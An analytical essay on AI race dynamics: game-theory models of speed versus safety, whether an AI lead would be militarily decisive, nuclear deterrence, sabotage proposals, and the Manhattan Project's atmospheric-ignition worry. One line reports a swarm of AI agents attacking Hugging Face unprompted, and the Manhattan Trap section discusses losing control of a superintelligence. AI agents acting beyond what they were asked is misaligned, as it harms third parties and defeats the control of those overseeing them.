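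A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the winner is dangerous only if every team is weak, which becomes very unlikely as µ grows. If every team knows all the teams' capabilities, a dangerous winner requires only that the top two be close. For two teams and a large µ, the risk falls in proportion to 1/µ² with private knowledge but only 1/µ with public knowledge. At low µ and low enmity, public knowledge can be safer, as in the third row.

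The result that parity is dangerous depends on the teams knowing they are level. If two teams have an enmity of 1 and a capability of exactly 2 each, both take full precautions when each knows only its own capability, because each expects to be ahead. When both know they are level, neither takes any. In practice, states probably have partial knowledge of each other's capability, and their beliefs about the gap will matter as well as the gap itself.

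Adding teams usually raises the risk, because the second-best of five is likely to be closer to the best than the second-best of two. The exception is private knowledge at high µ, where an extra team makes a weak winner less likely. Armstrong and colleagues mostly recommend reducing the number of teams and the enmity between them, for instance through mergers, joint projects and shared technology. They also suggest steering research towards approaches in which cutting corners gains little. They are more cautious about secrecy, which can lower the risk in some settings but makes it harder to build the trust an agreement would need.

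### Adding luck

The highest score always wins in this model, so even a tiny advantage is decisive. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops that assumption. It uses a number m, called decisiveness, to set how reliably a better score wins. A lead of 0.2 in the final score gives a 55% chance of winning when m = 1, 77% when m = 6, and 98% when m = 20. As m grows without limit, the leader's safety approaches D/e, the same answer as before.

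Luck can make parity much less dangerous. When two rivals are exactly level, cutting safety by a small amount raises the chance of winning by m/4 times that amount. Winning instead of losing is worth es, so the gain is mes/4 for each unit of safety given up. The expected loss is 1/2 per unit, because the rival that reduces safety has an even chance of building the AI. The gain and loss are equal when safety is s = 2/(me), capped at 1. For e = 0.5, the risk at parity is zero if m is 4 or less, 33% if m is 6, and 80% if m is 20, compared with 100% without luck.

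Emery-Xu and colleagues think m is low early in a technology's development, when nobody knows which approach will work, and higher once the remaining steps are clear. Risk would then rise towards the end of a race even if the gap between rivals stayed the same. They add that hype about rapid and certain progress can be dangerous because it makes states overestimate what they would gain by cutting corners.

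Luck also changes how information affects risk. In an example with e = 0.9 and µ = 1.44, public knowledge is riskier than private knowledge only when m is above 6. Below that, public knowledge is safer on average, because states that learn they are far apart compete less, which outweighs the danger when states learn they are close.

In this model, enmity (e) depends on the importance of the technology as well as on hostility between the states, since even bitter rivals would lose little if the other side got a slightly better fighter jet first. A belief that AI will give a decisive strategic advantage raises e by making the technology seem more important. Two governments could therefore become more willing to cut corners on safety because both came to expect more from AI, even if their relations had not worsened.

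Emery-Xu and colleagues also let the loser's project cause a catastrophe. Each side then has less reason to be careful, because some of the benefit of its precautions goes to the rival. Each side's safety falls by half when the loser's precautions count as much as the winner's, provided that neither side knows its capability, e is 1 and safety is not already at its maximum. This matters for AI because the project in second place could easily have an accident.

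In a further extension, they assume that autocracies mind a disaster less than democracies do, based on evidence that democracies take more care to avoid casualties in war. A democracy then chooses less safety against an autocracy than against another democracy, because it responds to its rival's lower safety. The evidence from war is a doubtful guide to AI catastrophe, since a ruler who is indifferent to his soldiers' deaths may still care a great deal about losing power to a machine.

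### Adding time

The draft paper *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) finds that a close race can be safer than one with a clear leader. In its model, two states move through three levels of knowledge about a risky technology, advancing at random times. In each period a state can wait, deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, which is the most dangerous choice, or deploy a weaker version that it understands better. A state that reaches the third level can win without risk. Disaster is worse than defeat for both states, so e is always below 1.

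A laggard in this model can gamble by deploying a weaker version of the technology now, or wait until it catches up. In one example, deploying the weaker version immediately carries an 11% risk of disaster, while a laggard that has caught up can deploy something equally capable with a 1% risk. If enmity is high and the weaker version has a decent chance of winning, the laggard gambles before it catches up, so catching up lowers the overall risk. If enmity is moderate, or the laggard's technology is too poor to win, it waits, and closing the gap raises the risk, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

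The difference comes from whether the laggard can win. Armstrong and colleagues' follower threatens to overtake but never wins, because the leader cuts just enough safety to stop it. Stafford and colleagues' laggard has a real chance of winning from behind, so it may take the risk itself. The leader may then deploy early too, partly to finish the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In both models, a rival that is hopelessly far behind is fairly harmless. The dangerous gap is one that leaves a "frustrated" laggard with a chance of winning. People seem to behave somewhat similarly. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) found that participants who fell behind tended to take more risks.

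Making the technology safer can also make a disaster more likely. In another example, with e = 0.3, both states hold back their most powerful versions as long as deploying them carries a risk of more than about 20%, but always deploy them once the risk is below about 17%. A safety improvement that lowers the risk from 21% to 16% would therefore increase the overall chance of disaster. Further improvements reduce the danger. At higher enmity, a safety improvement is less likely to have this effect because the states are already taking more risk. The defence of racing that relies on faster safety research has to account for the possibility that partial progress encourages deployment.

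Stafford and colleagues' results are probably optimistic, because when their model has several equilibria, they report the one with the lowest risk. In their model, the difference between the safest and most dangerous equilibria is largest in a middle range, where each state would refrain from the riskier choices only if it expected the other to do the same. Two states in that position might fail to reach the safer outcome even though both would prefer it.

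In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) examine a pact in which the laggard agrees not to pursue a dangerous technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. They find that when the rewards of being ahead are large, such a pact can prevent a race only if the gap between the rivals is in a middle range. If this is right, the best time to negotiate may pass as the rivals draw level.

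Other models keep the trade-off between speed and safety but change who is racing or who gets hurt. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more companies shifts effort towards speed and makes a catastrophe more likely if AGI arrives. Above a critical market size, companies race even though reaching AGI has a negative expected value for them. Giving each company more resources always brings AGI sooner, but whether this raises or lowers the risk depends on whether the market is above or below that critical size. The main result also bears on state projects, since it shows that a race can continue even when everybody in it would be better off if nobody reached the goal.

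In *To regulate or not* (2019), another model of an AI race, only a player who ignores safety can suffer a setback. A state would then have reason to fear its rival's recklessness only because it might lose the race. Stafford and colleagues tried a similar assumption and found that their main results held, although players no longer had a reason to hurry to pre-empt a rival's accident. This assumption poorly describes the catastrophes that concern this debate, but it may describe how officials think about accidents in a foreign laboratory.

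### Prisoner's dilemma or trust dilemma

People who think an AI race is unavoidable often compare it to a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by racing, whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, which game theorists also call a stag hunt, each side prefers mutual restraint even to racing alone, so it races only if it thinks the other side will. Promises of restraint can therefore be enough in a trust dilemma if each side believes the other, whereas in a prisoner's dilemma somebody has to enforce them.

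Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma but argue that even a state that races alone may not get a decisive advantage, because rivals could steal its AI models or attack its data centres. They therefore lower the value of racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's revised table, a state whose rival holds back gets 3 whether it races or not, so it has no reason to prefer restraint. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing never does worse and sometimes does better, so a state with the slightest doubt about its rival should still race. Restraint would be the better response to a rival's restraint only if mutual restraint were worth more than racing alone. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect cooperation to bring benefits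 of its own, which could make it worth more.

A risk of catastrophe that falls on both sides can make it too. Take L = 0.2, and suppose that if both states hold back, they eventually build AI safely and each has an even chance of getting there first. Mutual restraint is then worth 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6. A state that races alone wins unless there is a catastrophe, and if both race, each has an even chance of winning unless there is a catastrophe. One state's payoffs are:

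| Risk of catastrophe | Own choice | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% in any race | Hold back | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| | Race | 0.9 | 0.54 |
| 50% in any race | Hold back | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| | Race | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| 10% alone, 50% if both race | Hold back | 0.6 | 0.18 |
| | Race | 0.9 | 0.3 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma at a 10% risk but a trust dilemma at 50%, because racing alone is then worth 0.5 and mutual restraint 0.6. The game changes when the risk passes e/2, which is 40% here. That threshold is 5% for a state that thinks defeat is nearly as good as victory (L = 0.9) and 60% for one with L = −0.2. A state with an L of −1 or lower would never prefer mutual restraint to racing alone.

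The bottom two rows of the table are still a prisoner's dilemma, even though the risk is 50% when both sides race. The danger there comes mostly from competition, so a state that races alone can be careful, which makes racing alone tempting. Risk also comes from competition in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, where a big enough lead removes it completely. The game is a trust dilemma only if the technology is dangerous even for a leader with no close rival. People who think alignment is very hard will therefore tend to see a trust dilemma, and people who think it mainly takes time and care a prisoner's dilemma, even if they agree on how dangerous a two-sided race would be.

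Roussel and Lauwaert (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The 50% case shows how this could happen, but it might take a lot of trust, because a state should hold back only if it thinks its rival is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. If the risk in any race were 80%, a 17% chance would be enough. Greater danger makes cooperation easier here because each state has less to gain by cheating and less to lose by being cheated.

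Both sides also have to recognise the danger for the race to stop. If one government thinks the risk is 10% and the other thinks it is 50%, the first will race whatever the second does. The second will then race as well, because its payoff is 0.3 if it races and only 0.1 if it holds back.

Even when the risk is 50%, racing is the best reply to a rival that is certain to race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on that case, which they consider unrealistic because a state that races makes its rival more likely to race too. Whether to join the race depends partly on how much danger a second racer adds. Suppose one state racing alone creates a 50% risk of catastrophe, two racing create a 70% risk, and each racer is equally likely to win. Winning is worth 1, a rival's win is worth L, and catastrophe is worth 0. If L = 0.2, joining is better, because it is worth 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 and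 staying out is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1. If L = 0.6, joining is worth 0.24 and staying out is worth 0.3, so it is better to let the rival win.

Information has a different role in a trust dilemma than in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, because states need to know whether their rival is holding back. Inspectors could check this, but they may also learn how close the rival is to catching up. In a decisive race, that knowledge makes both sides less careful if the agreement fails. An arrangement that revealed whether a state was complying, but little about its capability, would avoid some of this danger.

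### Where the payoffs come from

In these models, precautions disappear as rivals draw level if small leads are decisive, both sides know the gap, and defeat is worse than victory. Precautions may survive if luck matters a lot or each side knows only its own strength. Changing one assumption often reverses a result, as with the laggard in Stafford and colleagues' model. A policy that works in only one of these models therefore deserves less confidence than reducing enmity, which lowers the risk or leaves it unchanged in every model that includes enmity.

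The payoffs have to come from outside the models, which can't establish what an American president would give up to avoid a Chinese victory, or how a Chinese leader ranks an American victory against a catastrophe. Armstrong and colleagues assume an e between 0 and 1, and Stafford and colleagues explicitly limit their analysis to cases where disaster is worse than defeat. A government that considers defeat at least as bad as disaster could behave quite differently.

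Observers also can't infer a race's payoffs from the race itself with much confidence. Two governments racing at full speed could be in a prisoner's dilemma, where only enforcement would stop them, or in a trust dilemma, where reassurance might be enough.

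## Strategic analysis: whether a lead in AI would decide a conflict

A state can justify racing at a serious risk of catastrophe only if a lead in AI would let it defeat another state. In the game models, the modeller chooses how much a lead matters, while strategists try to estimate this by asking what weapons better AI could produce and whether the other side could counter them in time.

### The case that a lead would be decisive

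In *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024), from his series *Situational Awareness*, former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a lead in superintelligence would decide a conflict. He compares it to the American-led coalition's advantage over Iraq in the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The coalition had no clear advantage in numbers, but its weapons were 20 to 30 years more advanced, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. It lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost between 20,000 and 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks.

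Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, so that a century of military progress might take less than a decade. A lead of one to three years in AI could then matter as much as the coalition's decades-long lead. Robots would also run the factories, so the leader would have more weapons as well as better ones. Like Bostrom, he thinks a lead of a few months could be decisive if AI improves fast enough.

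Chris Brose, the president of the defence company Anduril, fears that a country that falls behind in AI may find it "impossible" to catch up, Marc Thiessen reports in a *Washington Post* column, *The AI danger that matters most?* (2026). Brose argues that if the Soviet Union had pulled ahead in intercontinental missiles, the United States could have caught up by building them faster, but better AI helps to build even better AI. He wants the United States to be as careful as it can without slowing down.

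Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, also fears falling behind China, but he wants to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he writes that AI progress has sped up drastically since about the summer of 2026, mainly because AI now helps to build its successors. He was alarmed when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face without being asked to. He thinks an extra year or two of work on alignment could greatly reduce the danger.

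However, Amodei says democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes his reasons. Amodei expects Chinese projects to take the alignment risks that American companies are trying to prevent. He thinks that even if the Chinese projects avoided an accident, they could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones.

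### Whether a rival could catch up

Brose is right that self-improvement alone doesn't help a follower catch up. Suppose two countries' AI improves along the same path, with one country eight months behind. The follower reaches every level eight months after the leader, so the gap in time neither closes nor widens. How much the eight months matter depends on the speed of progress. If some measure of capability doubles every four months, the leader is ahead by a factor of 4. If it doubles every month, the factor is 256, and if it doubles every two years, only about 1.3. A lead that is decisive while AI improves very fast could therefore become unimportant once progress slows.

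A follower can also copy the leader, for example through distillation, which means training a model on the answers of a better one. The Straits Times' *US' Bessent warns 'nothing would matter' if China wins the AI race* reports that in September 2026 the FBI and two other American agencies accused Alibaba, DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of extracting "billions of tokens" (the units of text that models process) from American models since at least late 2024.

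In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, a speaker from an American AI company put the country's lead at six to nine months and thought it could be around 18 months without distillation. If so, distillation has at least halved the lead. But the speaker also said that distillation keeps the copier behind the frontier, so it could shorten an American lead without ever producing a Chinese one. These estimates come from an industry that competes with Chinese developers and wants the government to act against distillation.

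Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* also puts the top Chinese models several months or more behind, though The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) notes that they are often cheaper and, by some measures, just as capable. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, seems to agree that Chinese AI is behind. Thorbecke's *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* reports that he wondered whether it was advanced enough to encounter the dangers Americans were debating.

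Stealing a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, could erase the lead at once. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that American laboratories were so insecure that China could easily steal either their weights or their key algorithms, and then get ahead by taking fewer precautions. He also expected China to make up for less efficient chips by building more data centres, since in a decade it had added roughly as much electricity capacity as the United States has in total. The estimates from 2026 suggest that China still hasn't caught up, although a theft might not show up in its public models.

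A *Daily Caller* column (2025) argues that the United States should stop relying on inventing things first and defend its domestic market instead, because China will copy whatever America invents and produce it cheaply at scale. If copying is this hard to prevent, a lead in AI models won't last long enough to decide much, and the first step of the argument for racing fails.

The permanent Chinese lead that Brose fears would also require China to keep its best models secret. Many of China's strongest models are now open-weight, meaning anyone can download them, and the United States could catch up if China kept publishing its best work. But China might well stop publishing if it got ahead.

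### Disarming a nuclear rival

Iraq had no nuclear weapons in 1991, but China and the United States could each respond to a battlefield defeat with nuclear missiles. To prevent this with a disarming strike, Pimpale explains in *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, the attacker would have to destroy almost all the enemy's missile silos, mobile launchers and nuclear-armed submarines, so that those left could not do unacceptable damage. The launchers and submarines are harder to find than the silos because they move.

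Aschenbrenner suggests that better sensors could do this, even for the quietest submarines. He also suggests that mouse-sized drones could cross the border unseen and sabotage the weapons, and that robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* considers a "wonder weapon" that overrides cyber defences and disables command systems. The missiles would survive, but their owner might be unable to launch them.

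In *One Does Not Simply Dismiss the Nuclear Revolution*, the political scientist James Fearon argues that AGI will not end mutual nuclear vulnerability. The essay is in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection from the research organisation RAND and the University of Pennsylvania's Perry World House. According to Rendall and colleagues, his main reason is that states could adopt countermeasures that even a superintelligence would struggle to overcome. For example, a state might deploy decoys that sound like submarines, move its launchers more often, build more warheads, or keep part of its command system off any network.

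The arithmetic also favours the defender. Suppose a state has 200 warheads and an attacker has an independent 99% chance of destroying each one. Two survive on average, and there is an 87% chance that at least one does. Raising the success rate to 99.9% still leaves an 18% chance that one survives. To reduce that chance to 1%, the attacker would have to miss no more than about one warhead in 20,000. Aschenbrenner points to Israel's defence against about 300 Iranian missiles, of which it and its allies reportedly intercepted 99%. If the other 1% had carried nuclear warheads, they might have destroyed three cities.

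In reality the chances would be correlated. A single undetected submarine could launch many warheads, and a successful attack on the command system might disable the whole arsenal. Cyberattack is therefore probably the most worrying method. But an attacker couldn't test it on the real system beforehand, and would have to risk its own cities on an AI's prediction that it would work.

Whether a lead is decisive also depends on how much damage the leader will accept. A government that would run a 45% risk of catastrophe to win an AI race might also attack despite an 18% chance of losing a city. A more cautious government with the same technology would not attack, and its rival would remain safe.

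Some countermeasures are dangerous. A state that fears losing its missiles may plan to launch them sooner or automate the decision to launch. Rendall and colleagues mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for such automation. They also warn that even an unjustified fear of a first strike could make states quick to fire in a crisis. AI is hard to count, unlike planes or missiles, so both sides could enter a war expecting to win. An undetected cyber attack would make such a mistake more likely. Fearon himself thinks AGI could spread weapons of mass destruction to more people and undermine social cohesion.

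If Fearon is right that deterrence would survive, L should be higher as well. A country that lost the AI race but kept a working nuclear arsenal might lose allies, markets and influence, but its rival couldn't easily occupy it or choose its government. Avoiding such a defeat would justify much less risk than avoiding conquest. The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, takes the opposite view. The Straits Times quotes him as saying that if China pulled away on AI, "then nothing else would matter", and he indicated that the large American defence budget would not protect the country. His claim would be hard to believe if American nuclear weapons still worked.

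### From software to fielded weapons

A state could also use AI to win conventional wars, as Amodei fears China might do with drones. Bauschard objects that a better model isn't enough to produce drones. A country also needs minerals, factories, trained engineers and organised military units, and the country with the best model may be behind in some of these. The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model* predicts that the military that adopts AI fastest will win.

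Brose partly agrees. In ChinaTalk's *Serious or Not* he says industry can give the armed forces new capabilities, but the forces themselves have to rethink how they operate and organise. This limits his claim about unrecoverable leads, because a military that is slow to use a lead gives the other side time to respond.

Suppose a rival can design a countermeasure only once its own AI is as good as the leader's was when the leader designed the weapon. The weapon then goes unopposed for the length of the leader's AI lead, plus the time the rival needs to field the countermeasure, minus the time the leader needs to field the weapon. The table uses invented fielding times to show how much this period varies.

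| Weapon | Months to field weapon | Months to field countermeasure | Unopposed with 2-month lead | With 8-month lead | With 24-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber attack | 1 | 3 | 4 months | 10 months | 26 months |
| Drone swarm | 12 | 12 | 2 months | 8 months | 24 months |
| National missile defence | 36 | 12 | none | none | none |

A short lead is most useful for weapons that consist mainly of software. If a weapon takes years to build, the rival's AI has time to catch up and develop a countermeasure, and a rival that sees the factories being built can start even earlier. Automated factories would shorten the time needed to build both weapons and countermeasures. For a lead of only months, Aschenbrenner also focuses mostly on quick options: hacking that shuts down a rival's military, limited drone swarms that threaten its leaders, and biological weapons.

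He also expects economic growth, which might reach tens of percent a year, to make the leader dominant within a decade. Over ten years, an economy growing at 30% would grow roughly tenfold relative to one growing at 3%. But if the second economy reached 30% growth only eight months after the first, it would lose only about 14% relative to the leader. The leader could therefore become dominant through growth only if it kept the technology from its rival for years.

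### *The Manhattan Trap*

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman assume for the sake of argument that superintelligence would be decisive and that governments know it. They argue that a race would then be extremely dangerous for the country that hoped to win it. In their view, superintelligence would be decisive only if it brought a sudden leap in military power and defeated nuclear deterrence. If military power grew gradually, other states could keep up or interfere in time.

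The racing state would first have to avoid a war. A rival that expected to lose its nuclear deterrent might attack data centres and chip factories before the project succeeded. It could use cyber attacks, conventional weapons or even tactical nuclear weapons, and hope that the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman see only three ways for the racing state to avoid a serious risk of such an attack. The rival may not have noticed how important superintelligence is, but then it isn't racing and there is no need to race against it. The racing state may hide the project, but its construction sites, power use and staff would be hard to conceal. Or the rival may hold off because it thinks it can win the race, but then the race is too close for either side to spare time for safety.

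Better security would not solve the problem. If spies can get in, the rival can keep pace by stealing the research, as the Soviet Union did with the Manhattan Project. If they can't, the rival has more reason to attack, and concentrating the project in a few secure places makes it an easier target.

A state that avoided war would still have to control the AI it built. Katzke and Futerman don't estimate the chance of losing control, but they argue that if an AI could decide a conflict, losing control of it would be both worse and more likely. A system that could defeat every military could also defeat its makers' own. And if its capabilities suddenly rose by orders of magnitude, methods of control would have to keep working throughout, with little time to invent new ones.

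Even a controlled superintelligence could destroy the political system it was supposed to protect. The company, project leader or officials in command would have a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country, which would make a coup much easier. A race makes this danger worse because fast, secret development leaves little room for public oversight. This third danger may weaken the case for racing less than the other two, because losing the race might also lead to dictatorship.

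Katzke and Futerman conclude that both states would prefer mutual restraint if these dangers had even a "non-negligible" probability. That threshold is too low, because in the trust dilemma worked through earlier, a state with L = 0.2 preferred mutual restraint only if the risk exceeded 40%. Their example also shows why a government might build superintelligence despite a substantial risk. They imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it otherwise. If a Chinese victory counts as equally bad, a government concerned only with survival should build it at any risk of losing control below 20%.

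The trap applies to people who expect AI to give a sudden, overwhelming advantage. It applies less to those who expect a smaller or slower one, because slower progress is easier to control and less frightening to a rival. But a slow advantage is also easier to copy. To win safely, the leader needs AI to improve fast enough to stay ahead of rivals who copy it but slowly enough to remain under control, and nobody knows whether such a speed exists.

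Katzke and Futerman are optimistic about enforcing an agreement because they think inspectors could distinguish a superintelligence project from most civilian AI. Such a project would need the very largest data centres, and no economy would yet depend on it. Amodei's account of 2026 makes this harder to believe, because the self-improvement he describes is starting inside companies that already sell AI to the public. Inspectors would have to find out what a company was doing with its computers as well as how many it had.

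### Whether a rival would attack first

Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash (2025) doubt that nuclear states would launch a preventive attack over AI. One reason is that the attacker would risk nuclear war now to avoid a defeat that might never come. Its willingness to attack should depend heavily on how sure it is that the leading state's project would succeed.

Suppose the rival values a continued balance of power at 1, the leader's dominance at 0.2 and nuclear war at 0. It thinks the leader has a 50% chance of gaining a decisive advantage, and that an attack would cut this to 30%. Leaving the project alone is worth 0.6 and an attack that stays limited is worth 0.76, so attacking makes sense if the risk of nuclear war is below 21%. If the rival thinks the leader's chance is only 10%, and that an attack would cut it to 6%, it should attack only if the risk of nuclear war is below about 3%.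 The rival's direct losses in even a limited war would lower both thresholds.

The first premise that IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* examines is that China expects "near-total" disempowerment if the United States alone has superintelligence, meaning that the Communist Party loses power or China stops being a great power. This premise is about what China believes, so American statements matter even if they are wrong. *The Manhattan Trap* cites Amodei's earlier call for democracies to use AI to achieve "robust military superiority" as the sort of remark that would alarm Beijing and Moscow. *Against Aschenbrenner* similarly argues that describing AI as a contest for national survival helps bring about the dangerous world it describes.

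China might also respond outside American data centres. Bauschard cites a 2025 report in which FP Analytics warned that if Chinese leaders thought American companies were close to AGI, they might move against Taiwan or try to disrupt the American effort before its advantage became lasting.

Kreps, writing in the same RAND and Perry World House collection as Fearon, thinks faster development could make the world more stable. She thinks the main danger is the long period before AGI arrives, when nobody knows how powerful it will be and states may miscalculate. Brundage warns in the same volume that rapid development is already driving developers to cut corners. Faster development would help with Kreps's problem if AGI's arrival quickly removed the uncertainty, but a rival that learned AGI was both near and decisive would have more reason to attack than one that was unsure.

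In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose to keep the peace through a system of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. If one state makes an aggressive attempt to dominate through AI, its rivals sabotage the project. They might begin with spying and covert interference, go on to open cyber attacks, and bomb data centres as a last resort. If each state expects this, none has much to gain from trying.

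Researchers at RAND have criticised the proposal, including its comparison with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack that everyone can see. Under the AI proposal, a state would have to act before the danger appeared, and decide for itself when ordinary research had become an attempt at domination. It would also need to know that sabotage would work. Sabotage that delayed a project by a month might anger the leading state without ending its lead, while a strike heavy enough to end the project could start the war that deterrence was meant to prevent.

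The proposal could still work if sabotage were not certain to succeed, because a government that thinks sabotage has a good chance of ruining its investment may prefer to negotiate. Both sides could state in advance which activities would provoke a response. The proposal would probably work best against a project in a few huge data centres, and worst against one that had spread across many sites or needed little computing power.

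### Whether the leader spends its lead on safety

Aschenbrenner agrees that a close race would be extremely dangerous. He wants the democracies to build a large lead so that they can "cash in" part of it, for instance by pausing for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion or by giving alignment research a large share of the computing power. A two-year lead would still be 18 months long after a six-month pause. If the lead were only two months, the pause would erase it, and he expects the United States would almost certainly race without restraint rather than give it up. He dismisses a treaty as "fanciful" because each side would be too tempted to break it and race ahead.

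If the American lead is now six to nine months, a six-month pause would use up at least two-thirds of it. Amodei would like an extra year or two, which is longer than the whole lead, so he also wants to restrict China's access to advanced chips, chipmaking equipment and American models. According to Global Times' *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests*, he believes such measures could widen the lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years". If stopping distillation increased the lead to 18 months, democracies could, by his rule, slow down by one year but not by two.

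Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator quoted in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, calls it contradictory to seek China's cooperation on pacing AI development while trying to hold China back. A country could consistently want both, since a longer lead would give it time for safety work if China refused to cooperate. But if Katzke and Futerman are right about how rivals react, widening the lead would also make China more afraid of the American project, and so perhaps less willing to accept limits on its own.

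No single company can give up a national lead by slowing down. If Anthropic waited six months, another American company could overtake it, and the country's position would hardly change. In the second of the three steps in Amodei's plan, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. He says some of this is legally difficult and will need government support. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the plan but that President Trump rejected a slowdown. According to Kumari (2026), in *AI slow down*, Trump's reason was that the United States must not lose its lead over China.

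Brose's view that a lost lead can't be regained makes using any of it for safety look reckless. A government that agreed would want to keep every month, especially since it can't measure its lead precisely. If it estimates its lead at eight months but the true figure might be three, a six-month pause could give China the lead permanently. Aschenbrenner claims that the main safety benefit of being ahead is being able to use the lead for safety, but the more decisive a government thinks its lead is, the harder it will find it to do so.

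Anthropic has committed to the first step of Amodei's plan, which gives outside evaluators permanent access to the company, and OpenAI has said it will do the same. The evaluators could check whether a company was keeping a promise to slow down, but giving them access doesn't reduce the lead.

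## Nuclear history: the atmosphere, the hydrogen bomb and the missile gap

Between 1939 and 1961, American scientists and officials repeatedly feared that a hostile dictatorship was about to get a weapon that could decide a war. Each time they had to choose how much danger to accept to get it first. Some people call for a new Manhattan Project, modelled on the wartime programme that built the first atomic bombs, and both supporters and opponents of an AI race use that programme's history as evidence. Learning much about risk from such a case requires knowing what advantage people feared, what risk they thought they were running, how much risk they would have accepted, and what the rival was really doing.

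### Whether a bomb could ignite the air

In July 1942 J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon became director of the Los Alamos laboratory, gathered a few physicists in Berkeley, California, to discuss nuclear weapons. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among them. Teller asked what an atomic explosion would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei might fuse and release enough energy to make more nuclei fuse, and the reaction might then spread through the whole atmosphere.

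In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe describes what happened next. Oppenheimer called it "a terrible possibility" and went to tell his superior, Arthur Compton, who ran the project's Chicago laboratory. Meanwhile, Bethe worked out whether nitrogen nuclei could fuse in this way and found it "just incredibly unlikely". He thought this soon convinced Teller, and Oppenheimer too when he got back.

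*In Any Light* (Galison and Bernstein, 1989) places the worry slightly earlier. In this account, Teller's first rough equations for a hydrogen bomb suggested that it might ignite light elements in the earth's crust, but better calculations had removed this fear by the time of the Berkeley meeting. Either way, the physicists who had seen the figures stopped worrying roughly three years before the first atomic test, code-named Trinity, in New Mexico on 16 July 1945.

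The report that people usually cite, by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, is dated 14 August 1946, 13 months after the test, though one listing gives April 1946. Konopinski and Teller apparently wrote an earlier, unpublished report in 1943. The full written argument therefore probably didn't exist when the bomb went off, but Bethe's calculation did, and most likely so did much of Konopinski's work. Bethe said it was "absolutely clear" before the test that the air would not ignite.

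The argument in the 1946 report runs roughly as follows:

1. Nitrogen nuclei repel each other because they all carry a positive charge. They fuse only if they collide at great speed, so the air has to be extremely hot.
2. For the reaction to spread, fusion has to give the nuclei energy faster than they lose it.
3. In air this hot, the electrons have come loose from their atoms. The nuclei keep passing energy to them in collisions, and an electron that swerves past a nucleus gives off some of its energy as radiation.
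4. This radiation leaves the hot region without speeding up any nuclei, so it does nothing to keep the reaction going.
5. At lower temperatures, the air radiates energy thousands of times faster than fusion supplies it. The gap narrows as the air gets hotter, but the losses never fall below 1.6 times the gain. The air therefore cools, fusion slows down, and the reaction dies out.

A factor of 1.6 is a thin margin when the whole world is at stake, but the three physicists had deliberately overstated the danger. They assumed that practically every collision with enough energy would lead to fusion. They left out the reaction that releases the most energy, because it is rare, but assumed that every fusion released as much energy as the most energetic of the likelier reactions. The factor of 1.6 also leaves out the energy that fast electrons lose to light. And a bomb would first have to heat a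 ball of air more than 50 metres in radius to these temperatures, which no bomb then under consideration could come close to doing.

Even so, they ended the report by saying that the complexity of the argument and the lack of good experimental data made further work "highly desirable". When the question came up again in the 1970s, the director of the Livermore weapons laboratory replied that extremely conservative calculations had shown such a reaction to be "completely impossible" in the air or the sea.

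### Compton's three in a million

The famous three-in-a-million figure comes from a 1959 article in *The American Weekly*, in which the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Compton. In her account, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, Compton said he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the earth had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly less. He also told her it would be better "to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending mankind.

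Horgan gives the odds as one in three million, about a ninth of the three in a million that Inside Science gives. Inside Science quotes Buck's own sentence, so its figure is probably the one she wrote.

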